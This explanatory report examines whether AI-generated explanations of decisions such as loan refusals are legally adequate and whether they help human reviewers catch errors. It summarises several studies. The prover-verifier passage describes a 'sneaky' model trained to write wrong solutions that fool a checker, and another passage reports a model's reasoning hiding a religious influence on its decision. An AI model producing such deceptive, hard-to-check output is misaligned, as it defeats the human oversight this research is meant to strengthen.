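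Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules. Three of the sets covered who could receive food assistance, public housing or student aid in the United States, and the other four covered access to computer systems. A program applied the rules, so the right decision was known, and the models only had to explain the refusals. An explanation passed if changing the facts it named, but not the request itself, could have reversed the decision.

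When there were several reasons for a refusal, five leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI passed in 92% to 99% of cases. Open-weight models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed in 23% to 70%. All the groups did worse as the number of reasons grew. The leading models averaged 84% when there were four or more reasons. Among 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one correct reason, 37% would still have left the person refused.

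Even these figures overstate how useful the explanations were, because an explanation could pass without identifying which change the person should make. Thirteen of the models, mostly small ones, wrote directly to the applicant, and following their advice exactly worked in only 8% to 56% of cases.

Reviewers who check only whether the stated reasons are true will miss this failure. Three language models used as judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly for correctness, and those ratings barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. One judge, GPT-6 Luna, distinguished them much better when it rated whether acting on the explanation would work, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.62 for correctness, where 0.5 is guessing.

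The simplest remedy was to tell the model to list every rule that caused the refusal. This helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Telling the model to describe exactly what the person should change made almost no difference to the three models tested. Gemma-4-31B passed in 97% of cases when it had access to the rules and 58% when it did not. This matters for a bank that has one model make its decisions and another write its letters, because the second model has no rules to consult.

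The test simplified the real rules and drew cases evenly from all possible combinations of facts, so it does not show how often real applicants are refused for several reasons at once. In many of its cases, nothing the applicant could reasonably change would have reversed the refusal. An honest letter would have to say so, but the study did not measure whether models write this in their letters.

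The result points to a problem with Regulation B. A lender can comply by accurately stating its main reasons, but an applicant who fixes all of them may still be refused for a lesser one. European law gives more grounds for objecting to an incomplete list of reasons, because the CJEU tied the right to an explanation to the applicant's ability to contest the decision, and someone who knows only one of three reasons can't contest the other two.

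### What each law demands

The laws can be compared by what they require of the explanation itself.

| Law | True to the computation | Understandable | Help with contesting the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted by the CJEU | Yes, the procedure "actually applied" | Yes | Yes, with human intervention |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Not stated | Yes | Yes, with a review by the lender |
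| AI Act, Article 86 | Not stated | Yes | Indirectly, by supporting other rights |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Not stated | Not stated in the article | Yes, with human intervention |
| US Regulation B | Yes, the factors "actually considered or scored" | Only specific reasons, not how or why they counted | No right to a review |

"Not stated" does not mean that a lender may lie, because a false explanation could hardly be clear and meaningful and would probably breach other duties of fairness. But a lender could defend a simplified or partial account more easily under those articles than under Regulation B.

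A chain of thought is readable enough for the European rules, but a bank would have to test each reason in it before sending it to a customer. A mechanistic explanation alone would fail for the same reason a complex formula would. It could still help in the procedure for trade secrets, where a data protection authority with expert help could compare it with what the bank told Nora.

Provenance records would show Nora which of her data the system used. This is part of what the CJEU requires and most of what Colorado requires. Citations to the lending policy would help her argue for an exception, but they would not meet a duty to state the factors the system actually considered. A genuine rule trace comes closest to satisfying all of these laws, if the bank shortens it to the rules that mattered and includes every rule that would have led to a refusal on its own.

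Nora's bank has no such trace. At best, it might write to her that the system refused her because of her missed payments and the size of her repayments, and that the system approved the same application in 94 of 100 reruns without the missed payments. The bank might add that she can send evidence of her illness to an employee with the power to change the decision. She could understand that letter and act on it, and a regulator could repeat the reruns.

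## Do justifications help reviewers find errors?

The employee who confirmed Nora's refusal in forty seconds could have read the model's reasons in that time. Many experiments have tested whether reading such reasons helps people notice wrong outputs. Often, reading them just makes people agree with the AI system more, whether or not it is right.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps someone verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem afresh. Suppose an AI system says that a maze has a way out. Someone who gets only that answer has to trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws its route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. However, a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove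 that the maze has no way out.

Most explanations that researchers have tested instead show which factors influenced the system. A lender's model might highlight an applicant's low income, but that doesn't confirm that the applicant would fail to repay. Chance makes such predictions even harder to verify. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications, where one borrower defaults and the other repays. Nora's bank could verify that she missed two payments and that its policy makes an exception for illness, but it couldn't verify the prediction that she would miss more.

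Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one on lending, they did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when given only the AI's advice and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which may have made it look clearer than it is.

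They also argue that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. A correct route through the maze is useful even if the system found the exit in some other way. They limit this argument to such decisions and accept that explanations may have other uses in audits. The limit matters for Nora because reasons that can be verified may still leave out what influenced her refusal.

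### The cost of checking

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) reports experiments in which more than 1,500 people classified beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Most saw advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were, along with the system's confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer.

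On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Explanations generally raised accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong, so they helped little overall. On the book reviews, however, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because those mistakes were easy to spot and people had learned to rely on the AI less.

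Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied the cost of checking in five experiments with 731 people. Participants chose one of four exits from a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. The researchers measured

over-reliance = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

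Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares. A written route ("left, up, right") did not help, because people still had to trace it themselves. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

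These experiments support Fok and Weld, but the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible error, a route through a wall. A chain of thought may not contain such an error. When a mention of religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision, the model's reasoning about debts contained no visible mistake.

### Reviewing language models' answers

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources together. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, along with responses from a fictional language model called Theta. Participants did not know that Theta was right half the time. Its responses came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The explanations were post hoc rationalisations, because the researchers chose each answer first and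 then asked ChatGPT why it was correct.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Without explanations or sources, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people reject fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. Sources helped them reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, but adding explanations to the sources removed most of the improvement in rejecting wrong answers.

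Even with sources alone, people missed more than two-thirds of the errors. One likely reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Those who opened at least one rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were real and mostly accurate, whereas the pages that research agents cite often don't support the sentence that cites them.

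Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. An explanation can therefore help a reviewer when the error is visible in the text, as it was in the mazes.

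*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, also found that evidence without a verdict worked best. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, some with help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident and was right only 60.5% of the time. They compared ten groups of about 72 people, with each group seeing different parts of the fact-checker's work.

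People judging the same sentences as a fact-checker were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw search results and quotations from them. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could be due to chance. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, they were right 84% to 86% of the time if the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than people without help if it was wrong.

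A bank could apply this result by showing Nora's credit report and the relevant page of the lending policy to its employee before showing the model's recommendation. But it would need to keep testing the arrangement. In a later round, when the participants had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

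The newest of these experiments covers a wider range of tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI system was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. They combined three people's answers to each question and tested two kinds of help. In one, a Claude Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers with short reasons. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

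| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on questions Sonnet got wrong | Accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Sonnet's possible answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Gemini's division of the task | 64.5% | – | 21.8% |

An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would hardly notice that its reviewers were now correcting far fewer of the model's errors. Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. On two of the tests, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time, even though they did not know which answer Sonnet preferred.

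Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. People also saw the reasons and suggested answers together, so the suggestions alone might have misled them. Jain and colleagues separated evidence from verdicts, which makes their study more informative on that point.

### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train models to produce text that makes errors easier to find. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller one could check.

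They call the large model the prover and the small one the verifier. The prover worked on school mathematics problems and earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds, and repeated the process. Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions would all be correct, and the verifier would accept all of them and reject every wrong solution from a sneaky prover.

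The wrong solutions became harder to spot. In one, two flatmates needed paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covered 400. The solution's only error was giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they bought four gallons instead of three.

To test whether people could check the helpful solutions too, the researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each one without a calculator. People became slower and less accurate when they judged solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. According to OpenAI's summary, they made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models. With prover–verifier training, people's speed and accuracy improved from round to round. By the end, they could judge the trained model's solutions as well as the original model's, and the trained model solved many more problems than the original.

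The model trained for legibility solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". People also seemed to catch fewer deliberately wrong solutions in later rounds, but this evidence is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. Developers first train one model to find correct solutions, then train a second, called a translator, to rewrite them so that a weaker model can check them. This works better for mathematics than for Nora's refusal, where a translator could leave out what influenced the first model.

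The training also requires problems with known answers, which a bank rarely has for loans. And a model may be a poor substitute for a human checker. Li and colleagues' jury of models misjudged security analyses even when it had the reference answer.

### More trust and fewer appeals

Courts and companies may also want explanations because people accept decisions more readily when they receive one. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

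ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on seven-point scales. Explanations raised participants' confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 when participants were told how the AI worked and 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

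*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest decisions: respecting their dignity and correcting errors. The Dublin results concern respect, which is a good reason to explain a ruling. The release mentions no test of whether participants could tell a right ruling from a wrong one, so the study may provide no evidence about error correction.

A fall in appeals could mean that people are reviewing rulings better or worse. Suppose a court makes 100 unfavourable rulings, of which 20 are wrong. Without explanations, 50 people appeal, including 10 of the 20 people with wrong rulings. With explanations, 40 people appeal. If the explanations deter everyone equally, only 8 of the wrong rulings are appealed. If they help people recognise mistakes, 15 might be. Appeals would fall by 10 in both cases, and trust might rise in both.

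In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation when Theta was wrong and gave no sources raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7, while the share who answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. If an explanation had the same effect on Nora, she might not challenge a refusal she could have overturned.

### Comparing the five forms

None of these experiments compares all five forms of justification. Kim and colleagues come closest because they tested both sources and explanations, but their explanations were not chains of thought. The highlighted routes in the mazes resemble rule traces, though following a line is much easier than reading a lending policy. None of the experiments had people review an output using a provenance record or a mechanistic explanation.

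A direct comparison would need cases where the researchers know the right decision, which rules out past loan refusals. Researchers could write applications under fixed rules and plant different errors in them, such as a wrong income, an outdated policy, a forgotten exception for illness or an influence from the applicant's religion. They would then randomly assign reviewers one of the five forms of justification or none. A rule trace and a mechanistic explanation would have to come from different systems, so both systems would need to make the same mistakes on the same files. Otherwise, the study might measure which system's errors are more obvious.

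The study should include true and misleading versions of each form of justification, since reviewers won't know which kind they have. It should also test applicants, bank employees and specialists separately, since each group may catch errors that the others miss.

The researchers would have to count how many wrong decisions people reject and how many right ones. They should also vary the share of wrong decisions, because half of Theta's answers were wrong, and a reviewer who rarely sees an error may stop looking. Fok and Weld caution that, when interpreting the results, accepting wrong advice shouldn't always be treated as poor judgment. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, it's sensible for the person to accept its advice when unsure.

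The time it takes to check a justification also matters. Suppose 10% of a bank's decisions are wrong. One form of justification takes 20 minutes per file to check and exposes 80% of the errors, while another takes two minutes and exposes 40%. In ten hours, an auditor could check 30 files with the first and expect to find 2.4 errors, or check 300 with the second and expect to find 12. The auditor should choose the quicker form, but Nora has only one file to check and would be better off with the slower one.
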